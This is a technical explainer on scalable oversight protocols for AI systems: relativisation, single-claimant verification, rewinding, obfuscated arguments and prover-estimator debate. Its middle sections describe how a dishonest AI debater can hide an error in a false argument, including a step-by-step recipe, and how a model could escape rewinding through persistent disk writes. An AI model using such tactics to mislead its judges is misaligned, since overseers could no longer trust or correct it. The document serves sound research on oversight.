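Complexity theorists say that a result *relativises* if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The result that one claimant can prove anything in PSPACE does not relativise, and fails even for a typical random oracle, which gives arbitrary but fixed answers. The proof needs the oracle's answers at field elements to fit together, and a random oracle's do not.

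As Chen and colleagues report, UK AISI holds that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because people resemble oracles. One can ask them questions but cannot write them down as a formula. This is a rule of thumb and has limits:

- It applies to judges such as people. If a program can do the judging, stronger techniques such as sum-check are available.
- A result can relativise and still be useless in practice. An oracle open to everyone represents what people can and cannot judge, but not the limits of the AI systems that argue before them.
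- It has no precise definition of a result that fails to relativise, and someone may yet find an application that breaks the rule.

Debate satisfies the rule because the judge never has to ask about anything between two real options. Any problem in PSPACE corresponds to a game in which the claimant and the challenger take turns choosing bits. At the end, the judge evaluates a formula once on all the bits to determine who has won. If the formula contains a question to a lawyer, the chosen bits spell out an ordinary question about an ordinary passage, which the lawyer can answer. The same proof works for every oracle.

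Sum-check blends the two halves because the judge does not know which one contains the error. A capable challenger can identify that half, so the judge can examine it without blending.

### The limit for a single claimant

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol that lacks both the blending and the challenger can work for every computation. For any time limit t, some computation of about t steps with a random oracle has no such protocol in which the judge asks far fewer than t questions. This holds even if the parties exchange many messages, the judge has plenty of time for everything else, and the cheater has limited computing power.

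The proof uses a computation whose result changes if any one of t oracle answers changes. Suppose two oracles differ in one of these answers, so the claim is true with the first oracle and false with the second. An honest claimant can convince the judge when the claim is true. When it is false, a cheater can send the judge the same messages by following the honest claimant's instructions and pretending that the changed answer is still the old one. A judge who asks 10 of 1,000 questions has about a 99 percent chance of missing the one whose answer changed, and so usually accepts the false claim.

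A challenger could have named the changed answer, and the judge would have needed to ask only one question. A challenger helps most in this case, because the judge has no other way to learn where to look.

The theorem concerns random oracles and computations in which every answer may matter. People's judgements are not random, and many computations still give the right result when a few answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues show what a single claimant can achieve when either the oracle or the computation is restricted in these ways.

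### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change which questions the oracle receives later, so an answer counts as wrong if it is incorrect for the question the oracle actually received.

For example, a claim might need the support of a majority of 99 papers and have the support of 66. Even if 16 of the verdicts are wrong, at least 50 will still support the claim, so the computation tolerates errors in about 16 percent of the verdicts.

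The simplest protocol for robust computations uses a Merkle tree:

1. The claimant runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the list.
2. The claimant proves that, with these answers, the computation asks exactly these questions and reaches the claimed result. The answers are now ordinary data, so this part involves no oracle and Kilian's argument can handle it.
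3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the claimant open them, and puts each question to the oracle. If any answer is wrong, the judge rejects the claim.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, since otherwise robustness would have kept the result correct. The judge misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>2/ε</sup>, which is less than 14 percent. For ε = 0.1, the judge asks 20 questions and misses a false result at most about 12 percent of the time. With 44 questions, this falls below 1 percent. These figures don't depend on the number of listed answers.

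The Merkle tree does not protect against a claimant who can find collisions. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a protocol that is secure even against a claimant with unlimited computing power. In it, the claimant commits to its answers with a *checksum*. Its proof technique guarantees only that some valid list exists close to the true one. When later questions depend on earlier answers, there may be several such lists, and a cheating claimant could switch between them after learning which entries the judge wants to see.

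The checksum prevents this because any two different lists that are close enough to the same list have different checksums. At most one list near the true one can therefore match the checksum that the claimant sent. With a hash, two matching lists may exist but are hard to find.

This protection gives the judge more work. The checksum has to be longer if the claimant could change more answers, so part of the judge's work grows with ε times the number of answers, while the number of questions still grows with 1/ε. The judge can balance the two by choosing a smaller ε, because a computation that tolerates errors in a tenth of the answers also tolerates errors in a thousandth. For a million answers, setting ε to 0.001 makes both quantities 1,000, ignoring factors for the depth of the computation and the number of rounds in which it questions the oracle. The judge then asks on the order of 1,000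 questions, compared with 20 in the version with a Merkle tree.

### Rewinding the claimant

If the claimant is an AI model, the judge can hold it to its answers with less work. In cross-examination, the challenger questions copies of the claimant from an earlier point in the exchange, which do not know what has happened since. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge question such copies without a challenger.

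The claimant first works out an encoded record of the whole computation but does not send it. The judge then saves the model's state. To read each entry, the judge restores the saved state and asks for that entry alone. Each answer depends only on the saved state and the current question, so the claimant cannot adapt it to the other questions. The encoding uses an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places, so a few entries are enough to expose an invalid record. The judge then samples some of the oracle's answers, as in Chen and colleagues' protocol.

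The method requires about 1/ε questions and no cryptography, and it works even against a claimant with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptography as an advantage, because cryptographic assumptions are facing increasing scrutiny due to AI and it is unclear whether it is wise to rely on them when overseeing AI systems.

Rewinding requires the judge to restore all of the model's memory to its earlier state. If the model can write to a disk that the judge does not reset, its answers can depend on earlier questions, and the guarantee no longer holds.

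Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image as input and identifies the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many different sets of six pixels from the same image and checked whether most of its answers matched a proposed digit. The number of sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million.

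The judge needed about 76 questions at every size to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. This number depends on the computations' robustness, ε, which was typically about 0.31. If a false result requires more than 31 percent of the answers to be wrong, the probability that 77 random questions miss every wrong answer is at most 0.69<sup>77</sup>, or about 4 in 10<sup>13</sup>. For the largest computation, the judge took about an eighth as long as a direct run, and the claimant took about 60 times as long.

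The experiment shows that the protocol runs as intended, but not that real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the smallest computation tolerated errors in at least an eighth of the answers. They point out that the judge could have estimated such a majority without a claimant by asking the classifier roughly as many questions. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, and theirs did neither.

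### Oracles that are polynomials

Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial because, unlike a human oracle such as a lawyer, it has a meaningful answer at every field element.

For this case, Chen and colleagues have the claimant commit to two polynomials, G and F. G encodes the computation's questions to the oracle, so G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. F encodes the answers, so F(z) should equal the oracle's answer to G(z) for every field element z. The claimant proves that the computation reaches the claimed result with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random field element u, asks the claimant for G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u).

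That is the judge's only question to the oracle. If even one of the encoded answers is wrong, F differs from the true polynomial, and the two can agree at only a limited number of points. For a computation of a million steps, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2<sup>128</sup> elements, the probability that they agree at a random point is at most 10<sup>8</sup>/2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>31</sup>. The protocol also needs a cryptographic assumption to keep the claimant from changing its polynomials.

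Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, since any table of zeros and ones extends to a low-degree polynomial. But the judge needs a trusted source to evaluate this polynomial at a random point, and as with the eight numbers, that generally requires reading the whole table. The protocol therefore suits a database whose trusted operator is willing to do this work, rather than a collection of web pages that the judge can look up one at a time.

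### What the judge gives up

Each substitute requires something that a dispute with a capable challenger does not. The table assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

| How the judge finds the error | When it is available | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| A challenger points to it | the challenger can find the error and is willing to name it | a constant number |
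| Coin tosses | the claimant can state exact midpoints | at most one per run, but about 3T runs for a 95 percent chance |
| Sum-check | the computation has a suitable formula and no oracle | none |
| Random samples from a fixed list of answers | the result tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers | about 2/ε for an error below 14 percent |
| A random field element | the oracle is a polynomial of low degree | one |

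Chen and colleagues object that it may be unrealistic for debate to require two AI systems of equal ability, one of which argues truthfully. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI system can be trusted. This gap is real because the soundness theorems for debate give no guarantee if the actual challenger is lazy or colludes with the claimant. With a single claimant, the judge catches a false result with the stated probability even if no AI system is honest. An uncooperative claimant can only prevent the judge from accepting a true result.

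Chen and colleagues' main motivating example, a contract in which every passage must be correct, does not satisfy their own condition, because one faulty passage among 1,000 changes the verdict. Their remedy, taking the majority answer of several people, makes the verdict on each passage more reliable but hardly helps with the contract as a whole. If k people read each passage, there are 1,000k answers, and changing slightly more than k/2 of them, all about the same passage, is enough to change the result. The overall verdict can therefore withstand errors in only about one answer in 2,000, however large k is. The judge would need about 4,000 questions, which is more than reading every passage once.

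Their protocols also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If a person errs at random on 2 percent of questions, an honest claimant who predicted the correct answers fails at least one of 20 checks about a third of the time, and the judge rejects a true result. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but would then need to ask more questions to catch the same cheaters. Debate has a related weakness when people's answers vary, because the protocol with stated probabilities works only if small changes in those probabilities barely affect the result.

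Finally, the judge must already have a description of the computation and lack only the time to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single claimant could prove the result of a task the judge would not know how to carry out, and which realistic tasks are robust. A review that counts the verdicts on thousands of studies is a good candidate, and the judge can do without an opponent there. For the contract with one faulty passage, a challenger who knows which passage it is can still save the judge from checking the other 999.

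## When neither side can say which part is wrong

A challenger who knows that some passage in the contract must be faulty, but not which one, saves the judge no work. Descent requires the challenger to know, at every level, which of the answers below is false. A clever claimant can divide a false claim so that nobody, including the claimant, knows which answer is false. The result is an *obfuscated argument*, which both parties know contains an error that neither can feasibly find.

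### A factor that nobody can find

Suppose the claimant says that 91 is prime. A quick test refutes this. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>p−1</sup> by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The test proves this without revealing a factor.

The claimant supports its answer that 91 is prime with two claims, that 91 has no factor from 2 to 5 and that it has none from 6 to 9. It can stop at 9 because a number that is not prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 9.5. The challenger knows from the test that at least one claim is false, but not which. Because 91 is small, the challenger can try each candidate and find that 7 is a factor.

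Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 instead, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring challenge. A computer can show in a fraction of a second that it is not prime. The claimant says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below a number X and none above it, and chooses X so that both claims seem equally likely to be the false one. If the challenger could pick the false claim every time, about 1,000 choices would lead it to a factor. Winning the dispute is therefore as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

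Nobody is known to have done that. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026 and estimated that factoring it would be about 35 billion times as hard as the current record. The record is an 896-bit number, whose factors Weis (2026) published in *RSA-896*. Rumours in late November that AI had broken RSA encryption were false, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

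A challenger who guesses will almost certainly lose, because one wrong guess takes the dispute into a range that contains no factor, where everything the claimant says is true. The claimant doesn't need to know the factors either. It only has to choose X, so lying is far easier than refuting the lie in this dispute.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone. As a commenter pointed out, the challenger can prove that its test works, and the proof is short enough for a judge to read in full. The challenger can also explain that factoring is hard, so its failure to name a factor means little. The judge is much worse off when the true answer also needs a long argument.

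### Building an argument out of coin tosses

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for defending a false answer:

1. Find a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that is about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the sub-claim would really support the answer if one assumed it, and that it sounds like something an honest party would say.
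3. Assert that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. When the challenger disputes one of these two assertions, defend it in the same way.

The challenger has to decide whether to dispute a sub-claim without knowing whether it is true. If it disputes a true sub-claim, the claimant gets to defend something true. If it accepts a false one, the claimant can use that false assumption from then on. After many rounds, the claimant is either defending the truth or has collected so many false assumptions that it can support almost anything.

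In formal logic, one can see exactly where the error goes. Let F be the false claim, and let A, B and C be statements that are each as likely to be true as false, as far as anyone can tell. The claimant asserts A and "A implies F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false: "A implies F" if A is true, and A itself if not. (In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.) The claimant then backs each assertion with two more:

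- For A, it asserts (1) that B implies A, and (2) that if B implies A, then A is true.
- For "A implies F", it asserts (3) that C implies "A implies F", and (4) that if C implies "A implies F", then A implies F.

| If A is | and | then the only false assertion is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | 1 |
| false | B is false | 2 |
| true | C is true | 3 |
| true | C is false | 4 |

Each of the four assertions is false with probability 1/4. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, each 99.9 percent likely to be true, although both parties are certain that one is false. The challenger can do no better than choose at random at every level, so the judge's search becomes the random descent of the previous section, which would reach the false assertion once in 1,024 runs on average.

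Obfuscation is logically easy, since almost any unknown fact would do for A, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. Making it look natural takes skill. A judge would wonder what digits of π have to do with the question, so the recipe asks for sub-claims that an honest party might also use.

### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that people could do this in ordinary language. They published trees for false answers to three physics puzzles, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One tree defends the answer "It speeds up" with two sub-questions whose answers are both supposed to be yes. The tree is flawed if any answer does not follow from the ones below it, or if an answer at a leaf is clearly worse than the honest alternative. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every node, and at the early branches it was unclear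 which half contained it. A reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest party had spread its doubt evenly over the parts, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew up parts of honest trees for true answers. Two had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out. The parties stated how likely each answer was, and the widest gap at the leaves was about 100 percent against 96. To side with the honest party, the judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of an answer, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Another honest tree, for a puzzle about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest party would probably have lost at one of its nodes, because the argument needed rebuilding around gravity and the buoyancy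 of both water and air.

A judge can't tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one by its shape, because the honest trees were also long and a single error anywhere could invalidate them. An obfuscated argument also differs from the reasoning that led its author to the answer, but so does an honest argument when an expert relied on intuition and must construct a different case for a judge who doesn't share it.

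Spot checks don't help much either. Suppose a judge thinks an argument with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false leaf. If a randomly chosen leaf passes, the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50 to 50.02 percent.

In both cases, the claimant says its long argument is very probably free of errors, and the challenger says there must be an error somewhere. If the claimant wins whenever nobody can point to the error, a dishonest claimant can win with an obfuscated argument. If the rules favour the challenger, a dishonest challenger can defeat any long honest argument by saying it must be wrong somewhere.

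These trees are demonstrations and don't show how often the tactic works. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, one could build such a tree for every physics question they were studying. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The tactic also appeared in debates without a fixed structure, but its value was harder to judge there because a dishonest debater has many other ways to confuse matters. The trees do show that obfuscation needs neither cryptography nor a special kind of question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from them that debaters in some settings are likely to end up using obfuscation.

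### Small or robust

If the challenger can't do better than guess, the judge can rely only on arguments in which guessing would be enough to find a flaw. Barnes and Christiano name two cases. The argument may be small enough that a random search would find even a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are false.

Training an AI system involves many debates and a lot of computing power, so such arguments can still be too large for a person to read, but they have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification of this sort. The two options they see for those decisions are to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or to give up on checking each argument and look for reasons to trust what a model has learnt from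 its data.

In complexity terms, this is the limit to the class MA that Barnes and Christiano found for polynomial-time debaters. MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who can compute anything but may lie, sends one message to Arthur, who has only polynomial time and a coin to toss. Arthur checks the message and decides. A problem is in MA if, when the answer is yes, some message convinces Arthur with probability at least 2/3, and when the answer is no, every message convinces him with probability at most 1/3. Without the coin, the class would be NP. In both classes, the proof has to be short enough for Arthur to read.

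Debate between limited parties cannot settle any question outside MA, the class of questions Arthur can settle by reading one message from Merlin. Suppose the honest challenger is a program that runs in polynomial time and reliably beats anyone who defends a false answer. Merlin can send Arthur a program that plays the claimant, together with any solution it relies on. Arthur then runs it against the challenger and judges the debate himself. If the answer is true, Merlin can send the honest claimant, which wins, but if it is false, the challenger beats whatever he sends. Arthur can therefore settle the question from Merlin's message alone.

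This limits which questions the parties can settle, but a debate can still save the judge work, as the doubly-efficient protocols do. Barnes and Christiano gave up a larger hope about AI systems, which might have compact concepts that let them answer a question quickly even when an explanation in human terms would be exponentially long. They had hoped debaters could use these concepts to find their way through the explanation and show the judge only the disputed parts. But the concepts may not help with someone else's argument. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems about floating objects may know the answer to a new one immediately and still have no opinion on the 23rd sub-claim in an opponent's tree. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 percent sure of far more things than they could prove to that standard, step by step, to a layperson.

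### Writing everything out

Protocols in which the claimant writes a full transcript avoid the problem, because an honest challenger has time to search the whole of any argument short enough to write down. The claimant could not write out the argument about RSA-2048, which needs a claim for each of roughly 2<sup>1024</sup> possible factors.

The drawback is length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), by the team behind doubly-efficient debate, considers an AI system that solves a problem in T steps, each of which takes T steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has T<sup>2</sup> steps. If the parties could write out the AI's reasoning and then explain only the disputed step, they would need about 2T steps. For T = 10,000, that is 20,000 steps instead of 100 million.

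An obfuscating claimant can undo this reduction. It breaks the problem into 10,000 sub-questions that neither party can answer and gives them all the same convenient answer, knowing that one or two of the answers must be wrong. The challenger can't tell which answer to dispute without working through the explanation for every one, so the total is 100 million again.

In theory, the full explanation might never be exponentially long. Human judgement is a computation, and according to a widely held thesis in computer science, one reasonable computer can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still make the method impractical. If T steps of AI reasoning take T<sup>3</sup> steps to explain, 10,000 steps become a trillion. And if an argument is short enough to write out and search, Barnes and Christiano point out that one could skip the debate and have a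 model trained to imitate human judges check every step.

### Allowing only some decompositions

The judge could also require that the way a question is broken up be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the sub-answers change the parent answer only with small probability. This would exclude obfuscated arguments, whose conclusions fail if one assertion among many is false. Prover-estimator debate uses a condition of this kind. The condition also excludes some correct arguments, since the claimant may be able to prove a true answer efficiently only with an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

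Another possibility is to require the claimant to be able to answer the sub-questions it poses. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests testing this with planted questions. In the factoring dispute, the challenger multiplies two large primes it chose. It then asks a copy of the claimant that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a range where the challenger knows there is one. If the copy says no, as the claimant did in the debate, the challenger can show the judge the factor.

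This works only if the copy cannot tell a planted question from a real one, since otherwise it could bluff only on the real ones. A commenter asked what would happen if the copy said "I don't know". The judge would then need a reason to believe the planted question was no harder than the disputed one, and according to the reply, nobody knew how to make this precise.

The challenger also has to be able to create a question of the right kind with a known answer, and sometimes it can't. For example, suppose the task is to extend a given text so that the hash of the whole is a prescribed string, such as all zeros. Finding even one text and extension that work is as hard as the task itself, so the challenger can't plant an answer. If the required hash may vary from question to question, the challenger can easily pick a text and an extension, compute their combined hash, and ask for an extension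 of the text that produces it. For the physics puzzles, the challenger would have to invent a puzzle that is as confusing as the original but whose answer it knows, and it's unclear whether it can.

### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's update proposed that a challenger facing an obfuscated argument should start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. This would probably work for RSA-2048, because the challenger can explain why the claimant couldn't know what it says about the factors.

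One respondent called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would work in general. An expert may be suspicious of an argument because they have solved many problems and noticed that a certain approach tends to get messy, but that experience is hard to convey to a judge in a debate. The suspicion doesn't help if the argument looks fine to the judge. A dishonest challenger can also call an honest argument suspicious, and the judge then has to settle a vaguer question than the original one.

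Giving one side more computing power can sometimes settle the dispute. A reply in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this for tasks such as finding the best of many options, where a claimant might stop searching early and call its choice the best. A challenger with more computing power can usually find a better option, so the judge could check whether the answer changes depending on which side has more. This fails for factoring, where there is no partial progress short of finding the factor.

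### Assuming that every bad argument has an explanation

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* defends debate without starting from a claim tree. It assumes that if a proposal is bad enough, someone can explain to a person why it is bad. It calls such an explanation a *defeater*, and also assumes that a misleading defeater has its own defeater, and so on.

In the essay's example, a person asks two AI systems what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second then concedes. A system gains 1 point for an objection that the judge finds decisive, loses 2 if its opponent defeats its argument, and gets nothing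 for conceding. An objection is therefore worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as the opponent's reply. If both systems are honest, neither gains by making a false objection, because the other would refute it.

But honesty may not be the only stable way to play. If every argument, even a good one, has some false objection that the judge at first finds convincing, dishonest players can keep going too. The author later conceded in an added note that if a dishonest player can always find something convincing to say, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play. The essay also claims that debate reaches only NP, rather than PSPACE, because its judge assesses each statement on its merits and does not trust claims about huge computations merely because nobody has refuted them.

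A commenter argued that the essay's assumptions reintroduce the claim tree. If the parties can always find a defeater when one exists, their objections and replies form a tree that a person could check, and the parties must be able to navigate it, as in ordinary debate. For RSA-2048, a decisive explanation of the claimant's error exists, because a single factor is enough. The assumption protects the judge only if the challenger can also find that factor in time.

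## Asking the opponent for probabilities instead of a choice

In descent, the challenger must name a false answer, which it may be unable to do. In the dispute about RSA-2048, the challenger knew that one of two claims was false but could only guess which. It could still have said, truthfully, that each had an even chance of being false. In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, the challenger gives probabilities like these instead of naming a false answer.

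The claimant, here called the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims, and the challenger, called the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains almost nothing unless it can find a fault in the estimator's probabilities, whereas in ordinary descent the claimant wins if nobody can find the fault in its argument.

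### One round of the debate

The prover begins by saying whether the top claim is true. The estimator gives the probability that it is, and the prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims. A rule that both parties know turns the answers to these into an answer to the claim.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which makes 2<sup>q</sup> probabilities.
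3. Together these imply a new probability for the current claim. The prover gains if the estimator's earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.

For example, suppose the estimator has given a claim a probability of 70 percent, and the prover has said that this is too high. The prover splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true, and the estimator replies:

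| First subclaim | Second subclaim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 40% |
| true | false | 20% |
| false | true | 30% |
| false | false | 10% |

The claim's probability is now only 40 percent, so the earlier figure was 30 points too high, as the prover predicted. The prover gains 0.3 times the stake for this round, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover had said "too low", it would have lost that amount instead.

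These are averages. Under the actual rules, one combination is drawn at random using the estimator's probabilities, and the result is compared with the earlier 70 percent. The claim comes out true four times in ten, when the prover loses 0.3, and false the other six, when the prover gains 0.7, so the prover gains 0.3 on average.

The table also gives the subclaims probabilities of 60 and 70 percent, and the prover can now dispute either one. After d splits, the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. If the estimator gave it 70 percent and the prover said "too high", the prover gains 0.7 if the person finds the claim false and loses 0.3 if they find it true. If the claim refers to part of a longer record, such as one line of a calculation, the prover has to supply that part without seeing the rest of the debate, which serves as a commitment.

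The stakes rise by a factor of ρ (rho) at each step of the debate, from 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> in the first round to 1 for the person's final verdict. This factor measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. Before the first round, a program also draws "true" or "false" using the estimator's initial probability, and the prover receives a reward of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> if the draw matches the prover's answer.

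### One false subclaim that nobody can find

Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true. Exactly one is false, and neither party has any idea which. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0 of being true, then gives a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten combinations with exactly one false subclaim. These estimates are consistent with each other.

Each subclaim now has a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90 percent is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1 each time. One time in ten, it will pick the false subclaim and lose 0.9. Its average gain is 0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also gains it nothing on average.

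With q subclaims, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false. If the prover happens to pick a true one, the estimate is off by only 1/q. If the prover hides the flaw again among q parts of that subclaim, the error shrinks to 1/q². The estimator has found no flaw, but its probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty, and the prover knows too little to correct them.

The protocol asks for a probability for each combination of subclaims, because separate probabilities don't show how the subclaims depend on each other. In the RSA-2048 dispute, each of the two claims has a 50 percent probability of being true, but exactly one of them is true. Treating them as independent would give a 25 percent probability that both are true, which would contradict the test showing that the number is not prime.

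### Stability

A dishonest estimator can use the same method against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and the estimator again says that the claim is false and that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true. An honest prover can correctly say "too low" about any of them, but it gains only 0.1. The estimator is completely wrong about the claim, but it has spread that error across the subclaims, so it is off by only 10 percentage points on each. If it does the same at the next two levels, the final error is a tenth of a percentage point.

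Stability limits how thinly the estimator can spread an error across subclaims. A step is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the probability the estimator implies for the claim is within ρ·ε of the truth whenever its probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. Truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A subclaim's marginal probability is its probability regardless of the other subclaims.

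Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 600 papers support it, and 400 do. To make the claim false, at least 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong. If the estimator rates the claim as certainly false, every one of its combinations must have at least 100 of those 400 papers wrong. Its probabilities for the 400 papers are then off by an average of at least 100/400, or 25 percentage points, so at least one must be off by that much. An error of ε on each paper can change the claim's probability by at most 4ε, so ρ = 4.

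| The claim is true if | Subclaims that are in fact true | ρ | Smallest error per subclaim that makes the claim look certainly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| both of 2 halves are right | 2 | 2 | 50 points |
| more than half of 600 papers support it | 400 | 4 | 25 points |
| all of 10 subclaims are true | 10 | 10 | 10 points |
| more than half of 99 papers support it | 50 | 50 | 2 points |

In the first version of the protocol, from 2025, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability that depended on the answers before it. The definition of stability limited the effect of errors in these conditional probabilities and required ρ to be less than 1, so that errors would shrink on their way up the tree. The main theorem of that version was wrong. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen corrected it by using marginal probabilities, and ρ can now be greater than 1, but allowing this makes the honest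 prover's payoff smaller.

### What the corrected theorem guarantees

**Theorem 6.1.** Let d be the number of levels, q the number of subclaims per split, and n the length of the question in bits.

- *Completeness.* Suppose there is a prover that can answer the top question and every subclaim in its tree, and every step of the tree is ρ-stable. Its average payoff is then at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power the estimator has. If each of the two conditions fails on a fraction γ of questions, this holds for at least 1 − 2γ of them.
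- *Soundness.* For every prover and every η > 0, there is an estimator of size O(q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d²/η²) that keeps the prover's average payoff below P/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where P is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. The size is the number of gates in the estimator's circuit, and each gate may put a question to the prover.

A debate with one split and ρ = 4 illustrates completeness. The prover correctly says that the top claim is true, and the estimator says that it is certainly false. The prover loses its initial reward of 1/16, but replies that the estimate is too low. If the estimator then gives truthful probabilities for the subclaims, they contradict its earlier estimate by 1, and the prover gains 1/4. If the estimator instead stays consistent with that estimate, stability means that its probability for at least one subclaim is off by at least 1/4. The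 prover chooses that subclaim and gains at least 1/4 when the person judges it. In both cases, the estimator loses more than the 1/16 it saved by giving the false estimate.

With more levels, the estimator can postpone the contradiction, but each postponement divides the remaining error by at most ρ and multiplies the stake by ρ, so postponing never reduces the estimator's loss.

Soundness requires the estimator to give probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, a property known as *outcome indistinguishability*. The proof starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If the prover could use some test to tell the estimator's answers from the true ones, on average over many questions, the proof shifts the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. It repeats this step until no test gives the prover an advantage of more than δ, which takes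 a number of shifts proportional to 2<sup>q</sup>/δ². The estimator's circuit consists of these shifts, which require knowledge of the prover's behaviour, so the proof builds a different estimator for each prover.

Nobody can carry out this construction for a hard problem, because choosing each shift requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems that discusses the 2025 version, says that an exponential-time construction is probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

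Soundness also holds only on average. An estimator might keep a prover's total gains low and still let it profit from particular false answers.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, puts numbers into the bound and sets the constant hidden by the O to 1.

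To distinguish a truthful prover from a lying one, η has to be well below 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, say a tenth of it. Consider first a computation of 1,024 steps that the prover keeps splitting into halves, both of which must be right. In this case q = 2 and ρ = 2, and d = log<sub>2</sub> T = 10. For any T, an honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/2<sup>d+1</sup> = 1/(2T), here 1/2,048. The bound is then

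2 · 2<sup>6</sup> · n · 10² · 20,480² ≈ 5.4 · 10<sup>12</sup> · n.

Checking every step takes 1,024 checks. Larger computations don't improve the comparison, because the bound grows faster than T² while the number of steps grows only linearly in T.

The next argument has three levels with 16 subclaims each. A claim is true if most of its subclaims are, and at least 11 of them are true. The argument is 4-stable.

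| | Halves that must both be right | Majorities of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels d | 10 | 3 |
| Leaves | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| ρ | 2 | 4 |
| Honest prover's guaranteed payoff | 1/2,048 | 1/256 |
| The factor 2<sup>3q</sup> | 64 | 2<sup>48</sup>, about 281 trillion |
| Bound on the estimator's size | 5.4 · 10<sup>12</sup> · n | 2.7 · 10<sup>23</sup> · n |

The factor of 2<sup>48</sup> arises because the estimator needs a probability for each of 65,536 combinations, and the proof cubes this number. Adding levels doesn't help here either, because each new level multiplies the number of leaves by q = 16 and the bound by at least ρ² = 4² = 16. The bound can fall below the number of leaves only if ρ² is less than q and the tree is very deep.

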